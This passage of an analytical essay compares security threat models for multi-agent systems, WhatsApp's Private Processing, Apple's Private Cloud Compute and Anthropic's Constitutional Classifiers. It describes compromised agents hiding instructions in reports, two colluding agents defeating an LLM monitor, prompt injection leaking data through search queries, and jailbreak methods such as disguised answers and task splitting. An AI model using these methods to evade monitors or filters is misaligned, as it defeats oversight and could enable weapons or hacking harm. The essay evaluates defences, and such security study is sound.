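The models in the study date from 2024, and for each route the paper reports the worst result among three of them. Newer models can be much harder to fool, but not consistently. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of agents on the web, tried one attack 36 times on each of four models and reports success rates of 83% for GPT-5.2, 50% for GPT-5.4, 69% for Claude 4.5 and zero for Claude 4.6. Zero in 36 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

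How a system divides work among its agents also affects how often attacks succeed. In *Kaer* (2026), which used models from 2026, the overall attack success rate ranged from 8% to 65% depending on the system's design. In some of the successful attacks, a malicious agent reported that it had finished its task and hid an instruction in the report. The coordinator passed the report to the coding agent, which carried out the instruction with its own privileges.

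That attacker controls an agent, while Paul and Nandy's attacker does not, and a defence chosen for one attacker can be useless against another. *ORBIT* (2026) tested a language model that monitors other agents during coding tasks. The monitor cut the success rate of a single compromised agent from 72% to 12%. When two compromised agents worked together, they succeeded 30% of the time with or without the monitor.

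## WhatsApp's message summaries in the cloud

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the people in a chat can read them, not WhatsApp's owner, Meta. In 2025, Meta added an optional feature that uses a large language model to summarise a user's unread messages. The model is too large to run on a phone, so it runs in Meta's data centres, where it has to process the unencrypted text of messages that Meta has promised not to see.

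Meta's solution, Private Processing, decrypts messages only inside a trusted execution environment, the kind of isolated hardware in which Google now trains Gboard's models. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical description last updated on 20 October 2026, says that sharing messages with the system "does not make them available to Meta, WhatsApp, or anyone else".

That promise has to hold against Meta's own engineers, who write the software, run the servers and can enter the data centres. A user's phone therefore needs a way to check what a server will do with a message before sending it.

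### Meta's threat model

Meta published its threat model in April 2025, before the launch. The main asset is the messages, including unsent drafts. Secondary assets are the hardware and software that the protection depends on, and the encryption keys. There are three kinds of attacker:

- insiders with access to Meta's infrastructure, either malicious themselves or with accounts that somebody else has taken over
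- suppliers and other third parties with access to components
- malicious WhatsApp users who target other users

In one group of scenarios, an outsider exploits a flaw in the service, for example through prompt injection. In another, messages leak through error logs or compromised third-party software. In the third, insiders tamper with a server as it starts or runs, either remotely or with physical access. Meta assumes that insiders and suppliers act separately, so it treats as out of scope an insider working with the chip maker AMD, who could produce false evidence about a server.

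Meta developed the threat model to help it meet five requirements that it had set for Private Processing:

- **Confidential processing:** no other system can read the messages on their way to Private Processing or while it works on them.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** any attempt to change this either makes the system stop or becomes publicly discoverable.
- **Verifiable transparency:** outsiders can check how the system behaves.
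- **Non-targetability:** nobody can go after one user's messages without trying to compromise the whole system.
- **Stateless processing and forward security:** the system keeps no access to messages after a session, so a later break-in doesn't expose them.

The second requirement guarantees less than its name suggests. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), an audit by the security company Trail of Bits, describes the benchmark as "eventual transparency", meaning that malicious code may run for a while as long as somebody is likely to discover it eventually. Anyone whose messages were processed in the meantime would have lost their privacy.

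### One request, step by step

A request starts when the user taps a button. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), an audit by the company NCC Group, lists what the phone includes in the request: the texts of the chosen messages, the senders' display names, a random identifier and the phone's locale. Photos and recordings are not included. The request then goes through six steps, each of which addresses a particular threat.

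1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, a token that proves it belongs to a real WhatsApp user without showing which one. This lets Meta limit each user's requests without giving insiders a name to attach to them.
2. The phone sends the encrypted request through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay sees the phone's internet address but not the contents, and removes the address before passing the request to Meta. An insider then can't steer a chosen user to a compromised server.
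3. The server sends the phone an attestation, signed evidence of the software it is running. This exposes an insider who has substituted an ordinary server or altered the software.
4. The phone checks that Cloudflare, a third company, has recorded this software in a public log. Without this step, an insider could run malicious software on perfectly genuine protected hardware.
5. The phone sends the messages. A coordinating program passes them to the summarising model and has a second model check the summary against Meta's standards. Each runs in its own protected virtual machine, whose memory the surrounding server software cannot read.
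6. The summary returns to the phone in encrypted form and the servers store nothing, so someone who breaks in later finds no archive.

The token in the first step relies on some neat arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result on an ordinary computer. Let G be a fixed public point, k the server's secret number and Y = kG its public key. The phone picks a random value x, converts it into a point H(x), picks a second random number r and sends the server

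B = H(x) + rG.

The server checks that the account is entitled to a token and returns kB. Since

kB = kH(x) + rY,

the phone can subtract rY, which leaves kH(x). Later, through the relay, it sends x together with a cryptographic hash of x and kH(x). The server can compute the same hash, so it knows that it issued the token. But it saw only B when it did so, and the random r makes B look the same for every possible x. It can't match the token to an account.

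Attestation relies on a chain of signatures. When a protected virtual machine starts, the AMD processor computes a hash of its initial contents, called the measurement. A secure processor inside the chip signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of a public key created inside the virtual machine. AMD certifies the secure processor's signing key, and WhatsApp includes AMD's root key, so the phone can check the whole chain. The phone then sets up an encrypted connection that only the holder of the matching private key can complete.

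If everything works, the phone can verify which software will read the messages, but not whether that software is harmless. Users depend on researchers to examine the logged software and warn of any danger they find.

### Two audits before launch

Meta hired two companies to test the design and the code. One of them, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on its review in the first half of 2025, according to its *Public Report* (2025). The review produced 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, left one for planned development and accepted the risk of the other four.

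Trail of Bits sent six consultants for most of February 2025, a total of 12 engineer-weeks, and returned in the spring to check the repairs. It found 28 issues:

| Outcome | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | **16** |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | **4** |
| Left open | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | **8** |
| **Total** | **8** | **4** | **4** | **12** | **28** |

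Meta gave a reason for each of the eight issues it left unresolved. One was that an eavesdropper could record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later with a quantum computer. Meta replied that it was working on stronger encryption and that anonymous traffic makes such an attack unlikely.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* says that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but the full audit lists two high-severity issues as only partly fixed. One concerns which chips a phone will trust, and the other concerns whether outsiders can rebuild the software to check it.

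The auditors had the source code and working servers, and Trail of Bits also tried modified versions of the software that hosts the virtual machines. The auditors were therefore white-box attackers who adapted to the design. But an audit doesn't produce an attack success rate or show how many flaws remain.

The NCC Group and Trail of Bits audits both found that phones didn't check a server's patch level properly, that old software never expired, and that Meta could give individual users their own encryption keys. NCC Group also found that a host could attach extra network connections to a virtual machine, through which messages could have leaked. This flaw isn't among Trail of Bits' 28 findings. Two skilled teams working at about the same time each missed something, so a third would probably have found more. They also disagreed about the severity of the missing expiry date, which was one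 of NCC Group's three most notable findings but was rated informational by Trail of Bits.

### Valid attestations from compromised servers

Four of the high-severity findings would have let an insider read messages while the phone's checks still succeeded.

The first concerned settings that differ from server to server, such as addresses and certificates. The host supplied these to the virtual machine on a virtual disk after the chip had taken its measurement. One file on the disk set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. On Linux, a variable called LD_PRELOAD makes a program load extra code before its own. Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer with access to the host could disguise malicious code as one of the data files the machine expected, then use LD_PRELOAD to run it inside the virtual machine without changing the measurement.

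Meta had assumed that the measurement covered everything that determines which code runs. It now accepts only a fixed list of variables, whose values can be up to 50 characters long and contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes.

A similar gap involved the tables that tell an operating system what hardware it has. These tables can contain small programs, which the operating system runs as it starts. The host supplies the tables to a virtual machine, and they weren't part of the measurement either. Trail of Bits created a fake device whose start-up program wrote a recognisable number to a chosen place in memory, and then found the number there. A real attacker could have used the same method to read messages or keys. The failed assumption was that the host could describe the hardware without gaining control over the machine. Meta replaced the start-up software with a version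 that compares the tables with an expected hash. The measurement includes that hash, so a host can't change the hash unnoticed.

The patch-level flaw was in the phone's checks. AMD regularly fixes vulnerabilities in the secure processor's firmware, and a phone should refuse a server still running an old version. WhatsApp read the version number from the attestation report, but the firmware itself fills in that number, so an attacker who had taken over old firmware could enter the newest version.

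AMD's design already offered a better source for the firmware version. The secure processor derives its signing key from a secret in the chip combined with the firmware's version numbers. Firmware can compute the keys for older versions but not for newer ones, and AMD's certificate for each key states the version. WhatsApp now compares the report with the certificate and enforces a minimum version.

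The last of the four findings was that attestation reports did not show when the chip had signed them. Meta's design treated a report as evidence about the present regardless of its age, so an attacker who stole a virtual machine's private key once could keep presenting the old report indefinitely.

Hess and colleagues describe an engineer who buys an ordinary AMD processor, starts the genuine WhatsApp software on it and tampers with the memory until the key leaks. The engineer then installs the key on a machine inside Meta's network that intercepts requests, reads them and passes them on, so users would still get their summaries. Since the repair, each phone sends a fresh random number when it connects, and the chip has to include that number in the report it signs.

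Trail of Bits says that tests with deliberately faulty components would have caught many of the issues. In one such test, the consultants altered a file so it no longer matched its entry in the log. The checking program printed an error, but the main service started anyway. Meta's second requirement is that the system must stop in such cases, but apparently nobody had tested whether it did.

### Software that outsiders cannot rebuild

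The public log helps only if researchers can recognise malicious software. At the time of the audit, they had little chance of doing so, because Meta planned to release the software as compiled files, which are far harder to read than source code, and no outsider could rebuild them to confirm that they matched any particular source.

In Trail of Bits' example, a developer changes the start-up program so that it compares only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash when it checks the rest of the system. The altered program behaves normally in every ordinary test. But 4 bytes have only about 4.3 billion (2³²) possible values, so the developer can keep generating malicious files until one matches. Matching all 32 bytes would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which is far too many to try.

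Meta has since automated its builds and now tracks where each component comes from, which makes it harder for a single developer to slip in an altered file. These changes mainly help Meta's own reviewers. Hess and colleagues still rate the issue as only partly fixed because outsiders can't reproduce the complete software.

### Attacks on the hardware

All these repairs assume that the chip keeps its secrets. AMD doesn't promise this against someone who can open the server.

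Bakos Lang and colleagues point out an inconsistency in AMD's threat model. The processor encrypts memory, which makes sense only if an attacker might read the memory chips. But to stop anyone from altering or moving data, it relies on a table stored in memory without cryptographic protection, which works only if an attacker can't reach the chips. The two assumptions are consistent if the attacker is a thief who reads what remains in memory after a machine has shut down, but not if the attacker attaches equipment to a running server.

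In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a processor and its DDR5 memory to record the encrypted traffic. The equipment cost less than $1,000. The encryption always turns the same value at the same address into the same scrambled text, so an observer can see when a value recurs. The researchers used these patterns to recover secret signing keys used inside an AMD-protected virtual machine. On Intel's hardware, they obtained the keys that attestation relies on and could forge its evidence. AMD and Intel both responded that physical attacks are out of scope for these products.

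In older attacks, researchers had already extracted attestation signing keys from AMD's Zen 3 processors by briefly disturbing the voltage. They could obtain the keys for any firmware version, which also defeats the repaired patch-level check. Trail of Bits recommended that Meta use only Zen 4 or later, for which nobody had published such an attack. But Zen 4 servers use DDR5 memory, which exposes them to the kind of eavesdropping that TEE.fail demonstrated.

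The damage depends on which key the attacker gets. A virtual machine's private key is now of little use, because Meta's servers create a new one for each connection, and the attacker would have to keep extracting keys from a running server. The chip's signing key is far more useful, because it lets the attacker sign a report for any software, with any random number a phone sends. None of the four repairs would prevent this, and the phone's only remaining defence would be to refuse that chip.

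At the time of the audit, WhatsApp accepted any genuine AMD processor, wherever it was and whoever owned it. Keys from compromised processors were freely available online. An insider could therefore avoid the guards at Meta's data centres by downloading a key, or by attacking a processor at home.

Meta now records the certificate of every authorised chip in Cloudflare's log and watches its own servers for unexpected changes of identity. NCC Group considered hardware attacks infeasible as long as the log covers device identities. Hess and colleagues call the issue only partly fixed, because outsiders can't tell whether a listed chip is intact or even in Meta's possession. The log makes a chip bought elsewhere harder to use, but it doesn't protect against an insider who tampers with a listed server or gets another chip into the log.

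The remaining defences are the locks, guards and procedures at the data centres, all of which Meta controls. Trail of Bits suggested making these defences checkable by putting the servers in sealed enclosures, having an outside company inspect the seals, and keeping an essential key in memory that loses power when somebody opens the door. These measures had not been tested. The audit's threat model included engineers with lasting physical access to the servers but excluded specialised physical attacks on production machines.

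In its October 2026 description, Meta lists standard physical security and server monitoring that covers logins, new processes and newly attached devices. A passive device on the memory connection would presumably not appear in the monitoring records, though the shutdown needed to install it might. In the same document, Meta says it is working to keep memory encrypted so that it "cannot be inspected", which is hard to reconcile with TEE.fail.

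According to the same document, the Nvidia graphics processors that run the models have unencrypted memory. The link between processors, used when a model needs several of them, is also unencrypted. To protect the data, Meta relies on the chips' packaging, the speed of the connections and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping the link. These make an attack harder, but an attacker with enough money could build the equipment.

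### What non-targetability buys

If an attacker with physical access can defeat the hardware, the system needs to limit what they gain from one compromised server. Non-targetability is meant to do this by sending each request to a server chosen without regard to who the user is.

Imagine that an insider controls one server in a thousand and the system picks servers at random. A particular request then has a 0.1% chance of reaching the compromised one. If the insider's target asks for five summaries a day, the chance that at least one goes there is

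1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 14%, over a month,

and about 84% over a year. The insider has to wait, or compromise more servers, and both increase the risk of discovery. For someone who wants to read today's messages from one journalist, this is a serious obstacle.

Anonymous routing does not protect users in general. If the service handled ten million requests a day, the insider would read about 10,000 of them with or without it. The victims may still be identifiable once the server has decrypted their messages, which contain display names and whatever people say about themselves. An insider who collects everything can search it for the target's name. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggest removing more of the identifying details before the messages leave the phone.

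The routing also had flaws. Phones used to get the public key for anonymous credentials from Meta, which could have given one user a unique key and then identified them by any token made with it. The encryption key for requests sent through the relay had the same weakness. Even with a shared key, a malicious server could have sent one person a wrong value instead of kB and identified them later when their token failed. Phones now fetch both keys from Fastly, and the credential server must prove that it used the correct k.

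Meta left some smaller leaks open. Phones connect to a nearby Meta site, so an insider could narrow down the possible users by region and then compare when phones collect tokens with when they use them. Encryption also doesn't hide the length of a summary. Someone able to install an altered model might train it to write a much longer answer, often using invisible characters, whenever certain words appear, and then watch the network for long answers. Padding every answer to one of a few standard lengths would make this harder.

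The relay protects users only if Fastly and Meta don't cooperate against them. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users. The two companies' main reason not to help Meta spy is the damage to their reputations if anyone found out.

### Private Processing in October 2026

Since the audits, Meta has extended Private Processing beyond summaries to writing suggestions and chats with an AI, and the design also allows for calls and media. Some of these additions change the threat model.

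In the version the auditors saw, every request went through the relay. The relay is still always involved in choosing a server, but for some features the phone now connects to that server directly over Meta's network, which may reveal the user's IP address to Meta. An insider who already controlled the chosen server could then learn whose messages it was processing.

Meta says that random selection, a minimum number of servers to choose from and strict limits on retries still prevent targeting. The limit on retries is presumably meant to stop an insider who blocks a user's connections to honest servers, because a phone that kept trying new servers would eventually reach the compromised one. If one server in a thousand were compromised and the phone made three attempts, the chance of reaching it would be 0.3%.

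Web search is a bigger exception. When a question needs current information, the model writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta, which forwards it to a search company. Each query can have up to 100 characters and the model can send five per prompt, so one prompt can send out up to 500 characters, enough for a name, an address and a password. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the queries, shows the user each one and lets them turn the feature off.

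Meta's threat model doesn't yet fully account for this. It dismisses prompt injection on the grounds that features built on Private Processing share no data with anyone else, but a few pages later it gives injection as a reason for limiting the number of search queries. An attacker who got instructions into the text the model reads could try to make it put private details into a query. Trail of Bits had left attacks on the models' restrictions out of scope, while NCC Group had already warned that an injected message could leak a conversation through a link.

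Meta now also republishes its list of withdrawn software every three hours, and each signature on the list is valid for only 24 hours, so an insider can't keep using an old version with a known flaw for long. The host could defeat these expiry dates by turning back the virtual machine's clock, so the machine now gets the time from an authenticated server when it starts, then tracks it with a timer in the AMD chip that the host can't influence.

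The public log is described as "verifiable", but Meta acknowledges that it is still an ordinary list kept by Cloudflare. It lacks the linked hashes of a Merkle tree, which would let outsiders check that nobody had rewritten earlier entries. Meta releases the logged software to "eligible researchers" but keeps the models and their instructions private.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced a similar service, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. Its published requirements are almost the same as Meta's, including non-targetability and verifiable transparency. It also uses anonymous credentials and an outside relay, and devices won't send data to a server whose software isn't in a public log.

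Apple lets outsiders inspect more. It publishes the software for every production version, tools for running it in a virtual machine on a Mac, and the source code of some security-critical parts. Researchers can change the software and watch what happens, much as Trail of Bits did with WhatsApp's servers, without being hired by Apple. Trail of Bits recommended that Meta provide comparable tools. Apple doesn't publish all the source code, though, so researchers have to search for some flaws in compiled programs.

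In October 2024, Apple also announced rewards of up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs the attacker's own code on the servers with full privileges, and $250,000 for one that accesses users' requests. Unlike an audit, a bounty covers later versions and lets anyone try any method. But an unclaimed reward is weak evidence of security, because nobody knows how many skilled people have tried, and a criminal or a government might pay more for the same flaw. Researchers also work on a virtual copy, so they can't test the physical protection of the real servers.

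Apple makes more specific commitments than Meta about physically protecting its servers. It says it photographs their components in high resolution during manufacture, seals the servers and fits them with a switch that detects opening. An outside observer watches as staff inspect the servers again at the data centre. Apple also designs the processors and puts their memory in the same package, which leaves no slot for a device like the one used in TEE.fail. An attacker could still try other physical methods, and users have to trust Apple's account of most of these procedures.

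In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini, and that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute. Supplying the model therefore doesn't give Google access to the requests, but Apple has another supplier to consider in its threat model. Someone could alter the model before delivery to leak information through the length of its answers, as Trail of Bits warned in WhatsApp's case.

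## Claude guarded against users seeking weapons knowledge

The user is the attacker in this threat model, unlike in those for Gemini and WhatsApp, where the user is the person to protect. The attacker opens an account with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and asks for help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The asset is Claude's correct behaviour, which means withholding that help while still answering a student's chemistry questions.

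Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for weapons knowledge, but users can get round the training with jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) presented a further defence, a set of filters around the model.

### A novice with dozens of questions

The attacker has a basic education in science or engineering and wants to do something that normally takes an expert. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes this attacker most fully. Anthropic consulted outside specialists, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and expects the attacker to need weeks or months and to ask dozens of questions.

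Sharma and colleagues set three conditions for the model's help to make a real difference. The answers must be reliable, because a novice can't tell which ones are wrong. The model must help with nearly every question that comes up during the project. It must also give specific detail, so general knowledge doesn't count as harmful help.

The main concern is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. Anyone who has one can use the model as if it had no safeguards.

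A simple calculation shows why the number of questions matters. Suppose a project has n steps that must all succeed. Sharma and colleagues assume that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Going by their most successful tester, they assume that an attacker facing the filters gets full detail for 60% of steps and half detail for the rest. The chance of completing a step is then

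0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77,

and the filters reduce the chance of finishing the project by a factor of (0.95 / 0.77)ⁿ. For 50 steps, that is about 36,000. (The paper's simulation gives a median of around 100,000.) Sharma and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a novice could recover from a mistake by asking another question.

### Two lists and two filters

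The "constitution" in the method's name is a written list of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories cover obtaining, making and delivering the most tightly controlled agents, and evading the controls on buying them. The allowed list is much longer and includes common medicines, cleaning products and school laboratory work. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as forging an ID, because this filter is meant to stop only chemical weapons misuse.

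The filters caught far fewer attacks without examples from the allowed list. The researchers set each filter's sensitivity so that false alarms stay below a fixed limit. If a filter mistakes questions about bleach for questions about weapons, they have to make it less sensitive to everything.

A version of Claude without safety training writes example questions and answers for both lists. Other programs translate them, paraphrase them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers then train the filters on the results. If the threat changes, Anthropic can edit the lists and generate new examples.

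The input filter checks the user's prompt, and the output filter checks the answer as Claude writes it. After each token (a word or part of one), the output filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The user keeps whatever has already appeared. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, 117 had revealed something harmful before the output filter stopped them.

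### A bounty, an automated test and a public challenge

Because the threat model centres on universal jailbreaks, Anthropic gave human testers a list of forbidden questions and asked them to find one jailbreak that would get Claude to answer them all. A language model graded each answer by counting how many key facts it shared with answers from an unguarded model.

| | Private bounty | Automated test | Public challenge |
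|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 183 active participants | 10,000 generated prompts | 339 participants |
| Effort | Over 3,000 hours | No human attackers | About 3,700 hours |
| Success | All ten questions answered in at least half the unguarded detail | One harmful answer | All eight questions answered in detail by one method |
| Result | No success | 4.4% of prompts succeeded, against 86% without filters | One success |
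| Utility cost | About 44% of ordinary traffic refused | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | No published refusal rate |

For the private bounty, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 per report. Participants knew how the system was built and could usually resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. But the system refused 44% of ordinary requests, and few people would use such an assistant, so the result is weak evidence about a practical product. Sharma and colleagues later trained filters that covered the same range of weapons and refused about 1.74% of traffic. These filters blocked more of the attacks collected in the bounty than the first system had, but only in a static test.

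The automated test used only filters for chemical weapons, which partly explains the filters' low refusal rate. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, notes that the 0.38-point increase in the refusal rate was not statistically significant. The increase amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample. The filters also raised computing costs by 23.7%. Chemists would notice the filters more than most people, because they wrongly blocked 26% of a set of very hard chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set.

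The public challenge ran for a week in February 2025. The count of 339 participants includes only those who got past the first question, so more people presumably tried. Four people cleared all eight questions, all of them after the fifth day and each after at least 33 hours of work. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a novice would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in a product it could have repaired them.

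### What counts as a break

The same results can make the defence look strong or weak, depending on what counts as a successful attack. In the private bounty, over 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nine contained such answers to more than six questions. No report had fully detailed answers to more than five. A company that feared a single leaked answer would conclude that testers had broken the filters many times. In the public challenge, 339 attackers got an answer to at least one question, four got answers to all eight, and one did so with a universal method.

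The private bounty's criterion was also stricter than Anthropic's definition. A method that got full answers to nine of the ten questions would arguably work on the "vast majority" of them, but it would not have counted as a success.

Sharma and colleagues also excluded a report that at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, because a fault in the deployment had let through up to 128 more tokens after the output filter flagged the response. Excluding it makes sense in a study of filters, but an attacker could benefit from a failure in any part of the system.

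Another criterion is whether the answers would help anyone. Anthropic divided 24 people with no biology experience into three groups and asked them to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model with a working jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, while the unguarded group did significantly better. With eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that every jailbreak degrades answers this much.

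### One day in five

Anthropic deployed the filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. By then it expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most 10 to 20% of days, which is a weaker claim than saying nobody could find one.

That estimate depends on quick repairs. In one experiment, researchers retrained a filter on variations of earlier attacks from the bounty, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Training took under an hour, although deployment could take days. The false alarm rate on a set of hard biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

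Intermittent access is a serious obstacle for an attacker who needs advice over several weeks. Someone who had saved up dozens of questions could ask them all in a single day of access, but couldn't return for help with problems that arose later.

Anthropic also considered attackers who find or buy a secret jailbreak, misuse a trusted customer's exemption or steal the model itself. It judged all of these unlikely. A permanent bounty, initially worth up to $26,000, is meant to ensure that Anthropic learns of new jailbreaks early, but a malicious buyer might pay more, as with Apple's rewards for breaking into its servers.

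### Constitutional Classifiers++

The original output filter checked answers without access to the user's question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could disguise an answer so that it looked harmless without the question. Other attacks hid the request from the input filter. Both kinds of attack also make the model less capable. One attack lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%.

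The replacement filter reads the answer together with the question. It cost 50% more to run than the original pair, so the researchers put a cheaper check in front of it. In the final version this is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while writing. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger filter, and the system then combines their scores:

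final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score.

Paid testers attacked each version. A "high-risk" attack answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the unguarded detail.

| Version | High-risk attacks | Attempts | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
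| Small filter, then large filter | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then large filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in computing is clear, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and chance alone would have produced one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a method that got all eight questions answered.

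Results for the third version depended on who tested it. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found one, using substantial effort and automated tools. They report no such test of the final version.

They compare its refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, with the earlier 0.38%, which came from different filters and a small sample. The 0.073% in the table is a fairer comparison, and against it the improvement is modest.

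### Claude Fable 5 and a different attacker

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with additional filters for biology and chemistry. It gave the same model without these filters, Claude Mythos 5, only to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) that Mythos 5 could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors". Unlike the novice of 2025, these actors can check the answers, fill gaps themselves and make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

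Fable 5 therefore launched with almost all biology questions blocked. A blocked request goes to a weaker Claude model, so the user usually still gets an answer. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), rewritten lists of allowed and forbidden content cut rerouted biology requests by about 85% that August. Most questions about health and coursework now reach Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design are still rerouted. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development. An average refusal rate would not show this, because biologists are a small share of users.

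A dispute over hacking, rather than weapons, showed that the definition of a jailbreak can affect whether a model stays available. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that a narrow jailbreak should not force a recall. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new filter also flags harmless coding requests more often.

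Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks used for hacking. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. The scale therefore treats universality as a matter of degree, and even a narrow jailbreak can receive a high rating if its output is dangerous enough.

### Evidence from outside testers

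Anthropic wrote the questions, the grading rules and the criteria for most of these tests, so outside testing matters. The UK AI Security Institute and the US government's CAISI have attacked versions of the filters. Anthropic says giving government testers deeper access made their work more effective, but most public information about their findings comes from Anthropic.

Before Fable 5's launch, these two governments and private organisations tested its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic reports that none found a universal jailbreak, but it defines one here as a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, so the result doesn't directly cover weapons knowledge. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers consider the hacking safeguards extraordinarily strong.

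Some reports are less favourable. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* says that the UK institute made progress towards a jailbreak in its initial testing, but gives no details or source. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards shortly after its release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor.

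Outside testers have not had the same access to every later model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK institute had tested Mythos 5 but did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release.

### Attackers who need only one answer

The filters are least effective against someone who is missing a single piece of information. In the step model, a one-step project succeeds 77% of the time with the filters and 95% without them. A five-step project succeeds 27% of the time with them and 77% without. An expert stuck on one problem is closer to these cases than to the novice facing 50 steps, and needs only a narrow jailbreak.

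Anthropic replies that its filters are meant to block every harmful answer, including those an attacker could use after one short conversation, and that most jailbreaks make the answers worse. It accepts that its protection against these attackers is weaker and harder to verify. It left them out of its main analysis because it thinks they are less likely to succeed, though it acknowledges it could be wrong.

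### Harmless-looking parts

An attacker can also split a forbidden task into questions that look innocent on their own. Participants in the private bounty tried this, and in some of the most successful reports they reworded the forbidden questions to look harmless. Sharma and colleagues argue that these reports mainly exploited the grader, and that the answers were less useful than their scores suggested.

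Anthropic considers splitting up a task unlikely to give an attacker much help because it designed the filters to block such attempts. How often the filters succeed would need a separate test. A better argument is that a novice wouldn't know how to divide up the work or combine the answers. However, an expert would, and another AI model might do it for the novice.

The filters also evaluate each exchange separately, so they could miss a task spread over several conversations or accounts. Anthropic runs slower checks on past traffic, and for Fable 5 it keeps customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. The broad block on biology research helps too, since it stops many of the innocent-looking parts of such a task, but it also stops researchers who ask the same questions for good reasons.

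### Other models without the filters

Anthropic's filters run alongside Claude on the company's servers, so they have no effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without filters. Even a perfect defence for Claude would therefore protect the public only from what Claude can do that those models can't.

The closest evidence comes from the export-control dispute. Less capable models that Anthropic tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software vulnerabilities as the jailbroken Fable 5, so the jailbreak had given attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic hasn't published a similar comparison for weapons knowledge, where the result could be different.

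Anthropic has used two baselines to measure the harm a jailbreak adds. Its 2025 safeguards report uses the tools attackers had in 2023, so a newer open-weight model doesn't make a leak from Claude any less serious. The 2026 severity scale for hacking uses the tools available at the time of the assessment. If Anthropic applied that scale to weapons knowledge, a leaked answer would score lower once an open-weight model could also give it.
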